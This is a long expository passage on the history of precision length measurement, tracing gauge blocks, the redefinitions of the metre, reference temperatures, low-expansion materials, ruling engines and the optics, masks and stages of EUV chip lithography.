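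A doubling series needs the fewest blocks, but decimal sizes are easier to use. One of Johansson's early sets had 102 blocks:

- 49 blocks from 1.01 to 1.49 mm, in steps of 0.01 mm
- 49 blocks from 0.5 to 24.5 mm, in steps of 0.5 mm
- four blocks of 25, 50, 75 and 100 mm

To make a length of 38.27 mm, a machinist combines a 1.27 mm gauge block from the first group, a 12 mm block from the second and a 25 mm block from the third. The set covers about 20,000 lengths between 1 and 201 mm.

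Stacking gauge blocks to make a length works only if the joints between them add almost nothing. Johansson found that two very flat, parallel faces stick together after sliding against each other with a trace of grease between them. Machinists call this method of joining blocks wringing. The layer between the faces is about 25 nanometres thick. This was negligible in his day, but a block's official length now includes one layer, because laboratories wring one end of the block to a flat plate and measure from the plate to the free end. Stacks of three and six blocks can therefore have the same length without any correction for their joints.

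Johansson also needed to tie his blocks to the metre. According to Doiron (2007), in *20 °C*, Johansson sent a 100 mm block to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, in 1903 and asked at what temperature it was exactly 100 mm long. A year later BIPM replied that the temperature was 20.63 °C. He wanted blocks that were correct at 20 °C, so he made the next one 0.7 µm longer. In 1912 he sent four more, up to 100 mm long, and BIPM found all of them within 0.1 µm of their nominal size.

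By then the blocks had become hard to do without. When the First World War cut off the supply from Europe, the US National Bureau of Standards took up a method that the inventor William Hoke had proposed in 1917 and made 50 sets of 81 blocks. Hoke and the Bureau had to work out how to make the blocks, but they already knew such blocks were possible and could compare their own with Johansson's.

At this level, even the touch of a measuring probe affects the result. Doiron and Beers calculate that a diamond tip 6 mm across, pressing with a quarter of a newton (about the weight of 25 grams), dents steel by 70 nanometres and tungsten carbide by 40. Comparing a steel block with a carbide one therefore gives an error of 30 nanometres unless the laboratory corrects for it. When a 500 mm steel block stands on end, gravity shortens it by 45 nanometres.

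### From a bar in a vault to the speed of light

French scientists of the 1790s defined the metre as a ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator, but the working standard was a metal bar. From 1889 the standard was a platinum-iridium bar at BIPM, and the metre was the distance between two lines on it at the temperature of melting ice. Doiron explains that thermometers were then too poor for any other reference temperature. A laboratory could reproduce the melting point of ice without a good thermometer, and that point depends 3,700 times less on air pressure than the boiling point of water does.

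Laboratories could compare such bars to within 0.1 to 0.2 µm, but hardly anyone could compare a bar with the original. In a letter to Washington, BIPM's director Charles-Édouard Guillaume explained that the original lay in a deep cellar behind three locks. He held one key, the Archives of France held another, and the president of the governing committee, in Berlin, held the third. Countries relied instead on copies from the same batch of metal.

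Bars can also change. Doiron and Beers give the British inch as 25.399978 mm in 1895 and 25.399931 mm in 1947, so the yard bar had shrunk by about 1.7 µm relative to the metre. Comparing two bars cannot reveal which of them has changed. The American inch, which the United States defined from the metre, was 0.12 µm longer than the British one by 1947. Doiron and Beers state that this difference prevented complete interchangeability during the Second World War. But it was only 1.2 µm over ten inches, so it can have affected only very close fits and the gauges for checking them. The difference between the two countries' screw threads was surely the greater obstacle. Britain and the United States agreed on a common 60-degree thread in 1948, and on an inch of exactly 25.4 mm in 1959.

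A wavelength of light stays the same over time, and any laboratory with the right lamp can reproduce it. Michelson measured the metre in wavelengths of red cadmium light in 1892. Harrison's *The Challenge of the RULE!* describes how Michelson avoided counting some three million fringes. He counted the fringes in a short two-mirror standard, like the ones he later used on his screw. He then found how many times that standard fitted into a longer one, and how many times the longer one fitted into the metre, adding the leftover fringes at each stage.

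The change of definition took another 68 years. In 1927 the United States proposed cadmium light as the fundamental standard of wavelength, but the German physicist Wilhelm Kösters had found that krypton was better, and the international committee decided on further study. In 1960 it defined the metre as 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of an orange-red line of krypton-86, a single isotope like the mercury-198 in Harrison's ruling engine. The line's small width and slight lopsidedness limited its accuracy to about 4 parts in a billion, or 4 nanometres in a metre.

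Lasers appeared in the same year. By the 1970s several stabilised lasers gave better light than the krypton lamp, but none was clearly the best. So in 1983 the committee fixed the speed of light at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second instead of choosing one laser. The metre is now the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so a better laser can improve measurements without a new definition.

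### How a length reaches a workshop

The obvious way to use this definition is to time a pulse of light. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the metre in the SI* (2019) recommends this method for long distances, such as from the Earth to the Moon. But light crosses a metre in about 3 nanoseconds, so a laboratory would have to time it to about 3 trillionths of a second to measure a metre to the nearest millimetre.

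For shorter lengths, laboratories use an interferometer. They find the frequency f of a laser, calculate its wavelength as c/f, where c is the speed of light, and count fringes as a mirror moves:

length = number of fringes × wavelength / 2

A metre contains about 3.16 million fringes of the red light from a helium-neon laser. When the laser is locked to iodine vapour, its wavelength is accurate to about two parts in a hundred billion. BIPM keeps a list of recommended lasers and their frequencies, and a national laboratory that uses one must normally take part in an international comparison at least every ten years.

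Most of this accuracy is lost in air, which shortens the light's wavelength. Ignoring the air causes an error of 0.27 mm per metre. Laboratories correct for the air's effect by measuring temperature, pressure, humidity and carbon dioxide, but an error of 1 °C in the measured air temperature still shifts the result by 0.9 µm per metre. The same error in the measured temperature of a steel bar shifts the result by 11.5 µm per metre, so a good thermometer is even more important on the steel than in the air.

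Visible light is awkward for measuring objects only a few nanometres across, because one fringe spans 316 nanometres. BIPM also accepts a smaller length standard, the 0.192-nanometre spacing between layers of atoms in a pure silicon crystal, which is known to about 17 parts in a billion. BIPM's *Realization of the SI metre using silicon lattice parameter and x-ray interferometry* (2022) gives guidance on using it. In an X-ray interferometer, X-rays pass through thin blades of silicon, and their brightness rises and falls once each time one blade moves by the spacing of one layer. Carbon atoms in the crystal reduce the spacing and oxygen atoms increase it, so the user has to know how pure the silicon is.

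These methods remain in use. BIPM's *mises en pratique*, its instructions for putting the units into practice, now list 2026 editions of both the metre document and the X-ray guidance. The metre depends on the second, and BIPM plans to present a draft resolution towards redefining the second at the General Conference on Weights and Measures in October 2026. Optical clocks are about a hundred times more accurate than the caesium clocks used for the present definition, but even caesium clocks are far more accurate than any workshop's measurement of length.

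A factory normally gets its standard of length from a metal gauge that has been sent away for calibration. NIST's *Thanks, Bob*, a 2018 article updated in 2025, describes two car-sized machines that touch customers' gauges with a probe and measure the probe's movements with lasers, to about 10 nanometres. Customers then measure the same gauges on their own machines and compare the results. Recently a manufacturer sent NIST a part instead of a gauge. John Stoup of NIST expects a calibrated master part to at least double the accuracy of the manufacturer's measurements of similar parts, because it has the same shape, material and surface. An irregular part bends when the probe touches it, so his team repeats the measurements with different forces and calculates the result for zero force.

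The table compares the standards of length with two examples of gauge blocks.

| Standard or block | Approximate error or uncertainty | As a fraction of the length |
|---|---|---|
| Metre bar, 1889–1960 | 0.1–0.2 µm in a metre | 1–2 in 10 million |
| Krypton lamp, 1960–1983 | 4 nanometres in a metre | 4 in a billion |
| Laser locked to iodine | 0.02 nanometres in a metre | 2 in 100 billion |
| Johansson's longest block of 1912 | Within 0.1 µm in 100 mm | 1 in a million |
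| Commercial calibrated block (Mitutoyo) | 30 nanometres in 100 mm | 3 in 10 million |

The last row comes from the manufacturer's brochure, Mitutoyo's *Gauge block with calibrated coefficient of thermal expansion*. It gives a range that should contain the true length about 95% of the time. Although the two block figures measure slightly different things, the definition of the metre became thousands of times more accurate, while good blocks improved by perhaps a factor of three. Doiron and Beers wrote in 1995 that the best measurements of gauge blocks had hardly improved in 70 years. But ordinary industrial laboratories could by then make measurements that had once required a national institute.

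### Why twenty degrees

The thermal expansion of steel is one reason the blocks improved so little. A 100 mm steel block grows by about 115 nanometres when it warms by 0.1 °C. This is more than the 100 nanometre tolerance for the best grade of block that length in the American standard, so a length in a drawing is of little use without a temperature.

Before 1931 manufacturers could not agree on a reference temperature. Johansson bought measuring equipment from different firms and worked out which temperature each used. Reinecker in Chemnitz used 14 °C and Ludwig Loewe in Berlin used 25 °C. Two 100 mm steel gauges, one from each firm and each correct at its maker's reference temperature, would have differed in length by almost 13 µm when compared at the same temperature.

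BIPM wanted industry to specify sizes at 0 °C, the temperature used for the metre bar. Doiron illustrates the problem with steel and brass parts. If a steel ring and a brass plug both measure 100 mm at 0 °C, then at 20 °C the ring has grown by 24 µm and the plug by 48 µm, so the plug no longer fits. Parts that have to fit at room temperature should therefore have their sizes specified at room temperature. An international conference nevertheless approved 0 °C in 1915, but most of industry ignored the decision. Britain preferred 62 °F (16.7 °C).

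Johansson favoured 20 °C partly because it is a whole number in Fahrenheit, 68 °F, and partly because blocks at 62 °F warmed faster in the operators' hands, leaving less time for adjustment. When the Bureau of Standards asked American manufacturers in 1928, all those who named a temperature favoured 20 °C. The international committee adopted it on 15 April 1931.

Once everyone used the same temperature, steel's expansion mattered less, because most parts and machines are also steel. Doiron and Beers imagine a machinist making a 100 mm steel cube in a workshop at 25 °C. If the machinist matches the cube to a steel gauge block, both shrink equally on cooling, and the cube is correct at 20 °C. If the machinist matches it to a block that never expands, the cube ends up 5.75 µm too small. An aluminium cube has to be 6.25 µm larger than the steel block at 25 °C, because aluminium shrinks about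 twice as much.

Block and part must also be at the same temperature. The toolmaker Starrett advises standing blocks on a large piece of metal already at shop temperature, and says that measurements on the shop floor are rarely finer than 5 µm. For more precise work, the user must know how much the particular block expands with temperature. The expansion rates of most short steel blocks agree to within 4 or 5%, which leaves an uncertainty of up to 50 nanometres per degree in the length of a 100 mm block. Mitutoyo measures the expansion of individual blocks and reduces this uncertainty to 3.5 nanometres.

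### Guillaume's search for a cheaper metre

Platinum and iridium were too expensive for the standards that surveyors and laboratories needed. In the 1890s Guillaume, then a physicist at BIPM, was looking for a cheaper metal that would resist corrosion and keep its length. He tried nickel first. In 1895 his colleague Jean-René Benoît measured a nickel steel for the French artillery and found that it expanded about as much as brass, far more than iron or nickel. The following year Guillaume found a bar with about 30% nickel that expanded a third less than platinum.

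Most alloys expand by roughly the average of their ingredients, so both results were strange. Guillaume had the steelworks at Imphy, in central France, make alloys with different amounts of nickel, and he measured each one. Expansion was lowest at about 36% nickel, roughly a tenth that of steel. This alloy became known as Invar, for "invariable". Guillaume received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1920 for his work on nickel steels.

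Guillaume could not have predicted Invar from theory. Its explanation depends on the quantum theory of magnetism, and J. J. Thomson did not announce even the electron until 1897. As the alloy warms, its magnetic order weakens, which tends to shrink the metal and nearly cancels its ordinary expansion. Physicists still argue over the details. If Guillaume had known in advance that the expansion curve had a minimum, he would have needed far fewer samples, but he would still have needed the steelworks and BIPM's instruments for measuring expansion.

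Invar also slowly changes length over the years, and long heat treatment reduces this drift but doesn't stop it. In a table of typical values from Doiron and Beers, one grade of Invar drifts about 200 times as fast as gauge-block steel. Surveyors used Invar for measuring wires and clockmakers used it for pendulums, where temperature was a greater problem than drift, but it did not replace platinum-iridium as the standard of length.

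### Steel, glass and ceramics

Early steel blocks changed length over time too. Heating steel and cooling it suddenly hardens it, but also traps its atoms in arrangements that keep changing for years. Some of these changes lengthen the block and others shorten it. During the 1950s and 1960s, the Bureau of Standards and an American materials society sponsored tests of many steels and hardening methods. Metallurgists understood the causes by then, but they still had to try the combinations and wait for the results. This work led to the hardened steel used in most blocks today.

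Glass was the other way to reduce expansion.

| Material | Growth of a 100 mm length for 1 °C (Doiron and Beers) |
|---|---|
| Aluminium | 2.4 µm |
| Gauge-block steel | 1.15 µm |
| Granite | 0.63 µm |
| Tungsten carbide | 0.45 µm |
| Invar | 0.12 µm |
| Fused silica | 0.055 µm |
| Zerodur | 0.005 µm |

Zerodur is a glass-ceramic, a glass in which the maker has grown tiny crystals. When warmed, the crystals shrink and the glass around them expands, and in the right proportion the two effects nearly cancel. They cancel exactly at only one temperature, usually 20 °C.

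Donald Stookey discovered glass-ceramics by accident in the early 1950s, when a furnace at the American glassmaker Corning overheated by about 300 °C with one of his glass samples inside. He expected the glass to have melted, but it had turned into a hard, white ceramic. After that, chemists could choose compositions and heat treatments to get the thermal expansion they wanted, first for cookware and telescope mirrors and later for the mirrors of chip-printing machines.

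These low-expansion materials did not suit every use. One manufacturer sold gauge blocks made of Cervit, a similar material, but they scratched more easily than steel and tended to chip or crack when dropped. They also had little advantage in most workshops because their expansion did not match that of steel parts, and production stopped.

### The materials of the Mount Wilson engines

A ruling engine needs a frame that keeps its shape for years, slides that resist wear, and a surface soft enough for the diamond. No single material has all these properties, so the builders of Mount Wilson's second engine, "B", chose a different material for each.

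Babcock reports that the base was a single piece of high-grade cast iron on three supports. When iron cools in a mould, the thin parts solidify first, and the thick parts then shrink and pull on them. The casting retains these forces and warps slightly as they relax. The builders therefore heated and cooled the base repeatedly for two years before relying on it.

The builders used Nitralloy, a steel that hardens in hot ammonia, for the slides, the bearings of the screw and the worm that turned it. Nitrogen soaks into the steel's surface and forms hard compounds. The part doesn't have to cool suddenly, so it distorts much less than ordinary hardened steel. The builders then lapped the surfaces, which left them smooth, hard and free of stress.

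At about the same time, gratings changed from speculum to glass coated with aluminium. The observatory had set up a small foundry to cast speculum blanks for its earlier "A" engine, but speculum dulled the diamond and reflected violet light poorly. Strong adapted his method of coating telescope mirrors with aluminium in a vacuum, making the films thicker for gratings. The glass kept the grating's shape, and only the soft film had to take the grooves. According to Harrison, makers had once scratched speculum with chips of diamond, but could now press smooth grooves into aluminium with carefully shaped diamonds. The glass still had to be thick, because a thin blank could warp, as the metal blank of one of Michelson's large gratings had done, making the grating useless.

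Strong's films would have been difficult to make much earlier because they needed good vacuum pumps. But the idea of using them on gratings came from another branch of optics, and a maker who thought only about improving speculum metal might have missed it.

### What has to wait

Some of these processes are slow because heat or atoms have to travel through a solid. Molten glass that cools too fast sets with its inside hotter than its surface, and the stress can later bend or crack it. If a slab of thickness h cools at a steady rate R from both sides, its middle is hotter than its faces by

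temperature difference = R × h² / (8D)

where D is a property of the glass that describes how quickly heat spreads, typically about 0.6 mm² per second. To keep the difference to 1 °C, a slab 100 mm thick can cool by about 1.7 °C an hour, and takes about ten days to cool by 400 °C. A slab 500 mm thick takes 25 times as long, or eight months. The glass disc for the 200-inch telescope on Palomar Mountain cooled for about ten months.

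A disc with hollows and thin ribs on its back can cool much sooner than a solid one, because the heat has less material to cross. Nitrogen spreads into steel by a similar process, so a hardened layer twice as deep takes about four times as long to form, and a designer can save time by specifying no more depth than the part needs. Silicon crystals for chips grow by roughly a millimetre a minute, because the heat that silicon gives off as it solidifies has to escape, so a crystal two metres long takes more than a day.

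Other waits are easier to shorten or to fill with other work. Heating and cooling a casting for two years speeds up changes that might take decades on a shelf. The treatment also needs little labor, so a workshop can cut the screw meanwhile, or keep a stock of aged castings for future machines. A builder who changes the design of the base halfway through loses that advantage.

Checking that a material is stable also takes time. NIST does not accept that one of its master blocks is changing length until it has at least five years of measurements. If a laboratory measures a block six times at even intervals over one year, with a typical random error of 15 nanometres each time, it can determine the rate of drift to within about 18 nanometres a year. Spreading the same six measurements over five years reduces that uncertainty to 3.6 nanometres a year. To do as well in one year, the laboratory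 would need 25 times as many measurements with independent errors, or an instrument five times more accurate. Even then it would know only how the block behaved that year, and newly hardened steel often changes fastest at first.

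## Lithography machines and the tools they depend on

Lithography machines, which use light to print the patterns of computer chips, depend on low-expansion glass, laser interferometers, fine gratings and error maps. Machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light print most chip layers, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres for the finer patterns. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them for sale.

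### Printing one layer

A chip factory builds chips in layers on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across. According to the *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report, the factory first deposits a thin film on the wafer and covers it with photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that makers of holographic gratings also use. The lithography machine projects a pattern onto the photoresist. Baking and developing then leave resist only over the parts of the film that should stay, and reactive gases etch away the rest of the film. The factory may also fire ions into the silicon to change its electrical properties. It then strips off the resist and starts the next layer. Finishing a wafer can take hundreds of steps and up to six months.

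The pattern comes from a mask, a plate about 15 cm square on which every feature is normally four times its final size. The machine's lens or mirrors shrink the image, so an error of 4 nanometres on the mask becomes 1 nanometre on the wafer. Each wafer gets its pattern directly from the mask, so errors cannot build up from one wafer to the next.

The machine exposes one field of at most 26 × 33 mm, moves the wafer and exposes the next. By area, a wafer holds about 80 fields. ASML's current EUV machine, the NXE:3800E, is specified to process 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds, which leaves a fifth of a second for each field. The light forms a narrow strip, and the mask and the wafer move past it in sync, the mask four times as fast as the wafer.

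### What sets the smallest feature

The Rayleigh criterion gives the width of the finest line that a lithography machine can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer. It equals the sine of half the cone's angle, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever lies between the optics and the wafer. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the direction of the lighting and the quality of the resist.

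The theory of gratings explains why k₁ has a lower limit. A mask with fine, evenly spaced lines is a grating, and it splits light into several beams. To reproduce the lines, the lens has to catch at least two neighbouring beams and bring them together on the wafer. There they form fringes, as two laser beams do when they record a holographic grating. The fringe spacing is wavelength / (2 × sine of half the angle between the beams), and at the widest angle the lens can handle, that sine is the numerical aperture. Each spacing holds one line and one gap, so the width of the line alone is at least 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture, and k₁ for evenly spaced lines cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Factories usually work somewhat above that limit.

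| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Feature at k₁ = 0.3 | Limit at k₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV with water (immersion) | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7.4 nm | 6.1 nm |

In air the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, because it equals the sine of the largest angle from the vertical at which light reaches the wafer. Immersion machines keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, so an aperture of 1.35 corresponds to light arriving at up to 70 degrees from the vertical.

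A factory can print patterns finer than the limits in the table by splitting a layer between two or more exposures and printing the second set of lines between the lines of the first. Each extra exposure needs another mask and more processing, and any misalignment between the sets makes the spacing uneven. ASML's main argument for EUV is that one exposure can replace several.

A wider aperture also makes focusing harder. The depth over which the image stays sharp is roughly wavelength / aperture², or 124 nanometres at an aperture of 0.33 and 45 nanometres at 0.55. The machine has to keep the wafer's surface within that depth across the whole field.

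### Getting to 193 nanometres

In 1978 the American company GCA brought out the first successful machine that exposed wafers field by field. GCA's lithography business had grown out of the David W. Mann Company, which made measuring engines for the photographic plates of astronomers and spectroscopists. The machine used Zeiss lenses with a numerical aperture of 0.28 and violet light of 436 nanometres. With k₁ around 0.8, the smallest feature it could print was about 1.25 µm.

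ASML, which started in 1984, reports that it has improved resolution by a factor of a hundred in a little over forty years. GCA's machine and a current EUV machine differ in resolution by about the same factor. Most of that improvement comes from the wavelength, which has fallen by a factor of 32. The fall in k₁ contributes a factor of about 2.7, and the wider aperture only 1.2.

Each shorter wavelength required a new lamp or laser, new resists, and lenses that let the light through. The industry went from mercury lamps to lasers at 248 and then 193 nanometres, and planned to go on to 157. The usual lens material, fused silica, absorbs too much light at 157 nanometres, so lens makers turned to crystals of calcium fluoride, which were slow to grow in large sizes. In 2001 John Burnett and colleagues at NIST showed that even a perfect crystal of calcium fluoride blurs the image slightly, because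 it bends light by an amount that depends on the light's polarisation.

Within a few years, chipmakers gave up on 157 nanometre light and instead put water under the 193 nanometre lens. Light of 193 nanometres has a wavelength of only 134 nanometres in water, so they got a shorter wavelength than the abandoned light offered while keeping their lasers and lens material. Microscopists had long used liquid under a lens in this way. Engineers still had to stop bubbles and droplets from spoiling the wafers, but using water seems to have saved years of work on lens crystals.

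### Light from tin droplets

Every substance, including air, strongly absorbs EUV light at 13.5 nanometres, so no liquid or lens material helps. An EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

No practical laser produces enough light at this wavelength, so the machine makes it by heating tin. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, 50,000 droplets of tin enter a chamber every second. A first laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake. A second turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost some of their electrons, and the plasma emits the light. The lasers and their amplifiers deliver up to 40 kilowatts, and the source produces 600 watts of useful light, 1.5% of the laser power.

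The tin droplets are about 25 µm across, a third of the width of a hair, and travel at roughly 70 metres per second. At 50,000 droplets a second, they are 1.4 mm apart. A droplet crosses its own width in about 360 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so to hit it within a tenth of its width, or 2.5 µm, the laser must fire within about 36 nanoseconds of the right moment. That tolerance is coarse by this machine's standards, but it is hard to meet for every droplet, for months, without letting the tin coat the nearest mirror.

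The light source builds on equipment from other industries. The German company Trumpf, which supplies the lasers, had long made carbon dioxide lasers for cutting sheet metal, and inkjet printers already broke a stream of liquid into equal drops. The timing depends on fast light detectors and electronics, which are themselves made in chip factories.

### Mirrors that lose most of the light

A single polished surface reflects almost no EUV light that hits it head-on, so mirror makers coat the glass with alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary reflects a little light, and the reflections leave in step if each pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick, or 6.75 nanometres. With 40 or more pairs, the mirror reflects about 70% of the light. If the pairs are 1% too thick, the mirror reflects best at 13.6 nanometres instead of 13.5. A set of mirrors that differ in this way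 passes less light than you would expect from their individual reflectivities.

Making such layers required vacuum equipment that could deposit consistent films a few nanometres thick, and a way to check their thickness. X-rays reflect most strongly at angles that depend on the spacing of the layers, so a laboratory can measure the thickness of each pair of layers without cutting the mirror. Astronomers were early users of these mirrors. In 1987 Arthur Walker, Troy Barbee and colleagues used them on a rocket to photograph the Sun's outer atmosphere.

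About ten mirrors stand between the source and the wafer. If each reflects 70%, the fraction that arrives is

0.7¹⁰ = 0.028

or about 3%. Of 600 watts at the source, 17 would reach the wafer. ASML does not disclose the real figure, as heise online notes, and further losses probably make it lower. Raising the reflectivity from 70% to 72% would let through a third more light, and leaving out two mirrors would double it. Optical designers have to weigh that gain against the image errors that the extra mirrors correct.

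The lost light turns into heat. At 70% reflectivity, the first mirror would absorb 180 of the 600 watts. Doiron and Beers' figure for Zerodur implies that a mirror 50 mm thick grows by 2.5 nanometres per degree of warming. A patch only a tenth of a degree too warm therefore swells by a quarter of a nanometre, which is already too much.

### Why a mirror can only be as good as its measurement

A common rule in optics says that an image is nearly perfect if the errors in the light's path, averaged over the beam, stay below a fourteenth of a wavelength. For EUV light that is about 1 nanometre. A bump on a mirror changes the path by twice its height, because the light travels to the surface and back. Six mirrors form the image of the mask on the wafer, and if their errors are independent, the errors combine by their squares. Each mirror is then allowed an error of

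13.5 / (14 × 2 × √6) = 0.2 nanometres

which is about the width of one silicon atom. Real machines have to do better, since the rule describes a good image and not the best one possible. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* offers a comparison: if the mirror were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car. On a mirror half a metre wide, a toy car 3 cm high corresponds to 1.2 nanometres, which is plausible for the worst single bump if the average error is much smaller.

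The mirrors in an EUV machine depart from a sphere by amounts that vary across the surface. Rubbing two surfaces together produces only flats and spheres, because only those shapes keep fitting each other as they slide and turn. The maker therefore has to measure the mirror, calculate how much glass to remove at each point, remove it and measure again. For the last stages, a beam of ions knocks atoms off the surface, and a computer controls how long the beam stays at each spot.

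In the model e′ = r × e + f, an ion beam makes r small because it removes glass at a steady, predictable rate and doesn't press on the mirror. Most of the remaining error, f, now comes from the measurement. If the instrument shows a dip of 0.3 nanometres where the glass is perfect, the maker will lower the surrounding glass to correct it, leaving a real bump 0.3 nanometres high that the same instrument won't detect.

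The Hubble Space Telescope had this error on a much larger scale. The firm Perkin-Elmer polished its main mirror very smoothly, but one lens in the device that tested the mirror's shape was 1.3 mm out of position. The polishers relied on that device and gave the mirror the wrong curve, about 2 µm too flat at the edge. A simpler test had shown signs of a problem, but the firm trusted the device, which it considered more accurate.

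Optical workshops measure mirrors with interferometers, usually in visible light. With a helium-neon laser, one fringe corresponds to 316 nanometres of height, so detecting 0.1 nanometres requires measuring to about 1/3,000 of a fringe. Michelson could read a tenth of a fringe by eye, and Harrison's commensurator could read a fiftieth. The improvement since then came largely from electronics. In 1974 John Bruning and colleagues at Bell Laboratories built an interferometer that moved its reference mirror in small steps, recorded the brightness of the fringes with an array of light detectors, and used a computer to calculate the height at each point. Averaging many readings reduces the random error.

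The systematic error remains, because an interferometer compares the mirror with a reference surface that has errors of its own. In the 1990s Gary Sommargren, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, avoided this problem by replacing the reference surface with a pinhole. Light that passes through a small enough hole spreads out as an almost perfectly spherical wave, whatever its shape was before. The pinhole thus generates accurate waves without an accurate reference to copy, as the three-plate method does for flat surfaces. Patrick Naulleau, Kenneth Goldberg and colleagues at the neighbouring Berkeley laboratory used the same principle with EUV light from a particle accelerator, and in 1999 reported a reference wave accurate to better than a tenth of a nanometre. Their instrument tested assembled sets of mirrors at the wavelength the coatings were designed for, so it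 could also detect errors that visible light would miss.

Air currents shift the interference fringes, so Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML, measures its largest EUV mirrors in vacuum chambers. A mirror also sags under its own weight by far more than 0.2 nanometres, so Zeiss must either support it during the test exactly as the machine will or calculate the difference in sag. These difficulties help to explain why only one firm supplies some of these mirrors, even though the principles have been public since the 1990s. A Chinese programme to build EUV machines has reportedly had trouble with the same parts.

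### The mask

In a DUV machine, light shines through the mask, but an EUV mask has to be a mirror too, with a pattern of absorbing material on top of its reflective layers. If a bump 3.4 nanometres high lies under those layers, the light reflected above it travels half a wavelength less than the light around it and arrives out of step, which can leave a dark spot in the image. Mask makers must therefore find bumps a few nanometres high on a plate 15 cm wide.

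The mask also has to be flat. Light strikes it at about 6 degrees from the perpendicular, so that the reflected beam can leave on the other side. If part of the mask is 40 nanometres too high, the reflected pattern shifts sideways by 40 × tan 6°, or about 4 nanometres, which becomes a shift of about 1 nanometre on the wafer. Three-flat tests and the methods derived from them made it possible to measure a plate this flat.

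The tilt becomes a bigger problem as the aperture grows. With an aperture of 0.33 and fourfold reduction, the cone of light at the mask extends 4.7 degrees on either side of its axis, so the incoming and outgoing cones barely avoid overlapping. At 0.55, they would extend 7.9 degrees and overlap. The high-aperture machine therefore reduces the image fourfold in one direction and eightfold in the other, where the cone narrows to 3.9 degrees. A mask of the usual size then covers only half the usual field, so a chip larger than 26 × 16.5 mm needs two accurately joined exposures, a technique called stitching.

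An electron beam draws the original pattern on the mask. It can draw much finer lines than light can print, but it takes many hours to work its way across the plate, whereas the lithography machine copies the result in a fifth of a second. Grating makers similarly rule one master slowly and cast many copies from it.

### Moving the wafer and knowing where it is

On the most advanced chips, each layer has to line up with the one beneath it to within about a nanometre. Many parts of the machine contribute to the alignment error. Ten independent sources of 0.3 nanometres each would combine to 0.95 nanometres (0.3 × √10), almost the whole allowance.

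Temperature changes can account for a large share of the alignment error allowed between layers. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts in a million per degree, so if the wafer warms by a thousandth of a degree between layers, points at its edge, 150 mm from the centre, move by 0.4 nanometres. Besides controlling the temperature, the machine measures marks that earlier layers left on the wafer and stretches or shifts the next image to fit. Many ASML machines have two wafer stages, so one wafer can be measured while another is being exposed.

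In an EUV machine, magnets lift and drive the stage that carries the wafer. Several times a second, the stage accelerates, moves at a constant speed through the exposure and reverses direction. A screw could not drive it this way, and an air bearing, which floats a part on a thin film of gas, would leak gas into the machine's vacuum. Because nothing touches the stage, friction doesn't limit how finely it can move, but there is also no slide to hold it straight. Its accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on sensors and on control electronics that respond thousands of times a second.

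Early machines measured the stage's position with laser interferometers, as Harrison's ruling engines did. The laser's wavelength in air depends on the air's temperature. To measure 300 mm to within 0.3 nanometres, the machine would have to measure the temperature along the beam to about a thousandth of a degree, which is difficult because the moving stage stirs the air.

For its more advanced DUV machines, ASML replaced the interferometer's long beams with gratings, which had themselves needed interferometers to become accurate. A plate with fine lines in two directions lies parallel to the wafer, and sensors a centimetre or two away measure the stage's position from the light that the plate diffracts. The light crosses so little air that disturbances in the air hardly affect the measurement.

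The machine's builders have to map the errors in the grating plate itself. Hocken and Borchardt's method of turning the plate by 90 degrees finds many of them, but it misses any error pattern that looks the same after a quarter turn, just as the three-plate method misses fourfold saddles. In 1985 Michael Raugh showed that also shifting the plate sideways and measuring it again can expose these patterns. Absolute length still has to come from another source, but a chip works well even if every layer is too large by the same tiny fraction.

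### Where the decades went

EUV lithography began in the mid-1980s, when Hiroo Kinoshita at the Japanese telephone company NTT used multilayer mirrors to project a pattern with very short wavelengths. American laboratories soon took up similar work. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed a company to pay three US national laboratories to develop the technology. According to heise online, ASML had a working prototype in 2001, research partners such as the Belgian institute imec received machines from 2006, and Samsung and TSMC introduced the first commercial processes in 2018 and 2019.

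| Interval | What engineers mainly worked on |
|---|---|
| Mid-1980s to 2001 | Coatings that reflect enough light; mirrors of the right shape and ways to measure them; a first full-size image |
| 2001 to 2006 | Larger optics, vacuum stages and a machine that outside researchers could operate |
| 2006 to 2018–19 | A brighter source; control of tin contamination; masks without defects; resists; reliability |
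| About 2015 to 2026 | Larger mirrors, a wider aperture and a faster mask stage |

The longest wait began in 2006, although the machine already worked in principle. Around 2011 the light source gave only about 10 watts, whereas production needed about 250, a level that ASML first demonstrated in 2017. At 10 watts, an exposure takes 25 times as long, and a machine that prints a handful of wafers an hour cannot pay for itself. According to heise online, contamination from tin splatter also contributed to the delay. Flattening each droplet with a first pulse helped with both problems, because the second pulse then heats more of the tin and leaves less to splash.

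That first pulse was a change of procedure more than a new component, so someone might have thought of it sooner. But engineers could hardly have found the best shape and timing without a running source, since the behaviour of exploding tin is hard to calculate. Showing that the source stays clean for months also takes months. heise online reports that ASML also almost ran out of money, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in the company and helped pay for its research.

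ASML says it worked for almost ten years on its high-aperture machines before the EXE:5200B met its full specification at a customer's site in 2025. The company already had experience, the light source, customers and most of the supply chain, and it designed the new machines to share as many parts as possible with the old ones. But the larger mirrors needed new polishing and measuring equipment, which Zeiss had to build before it could finish the mirrors.

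### Chips for making chips

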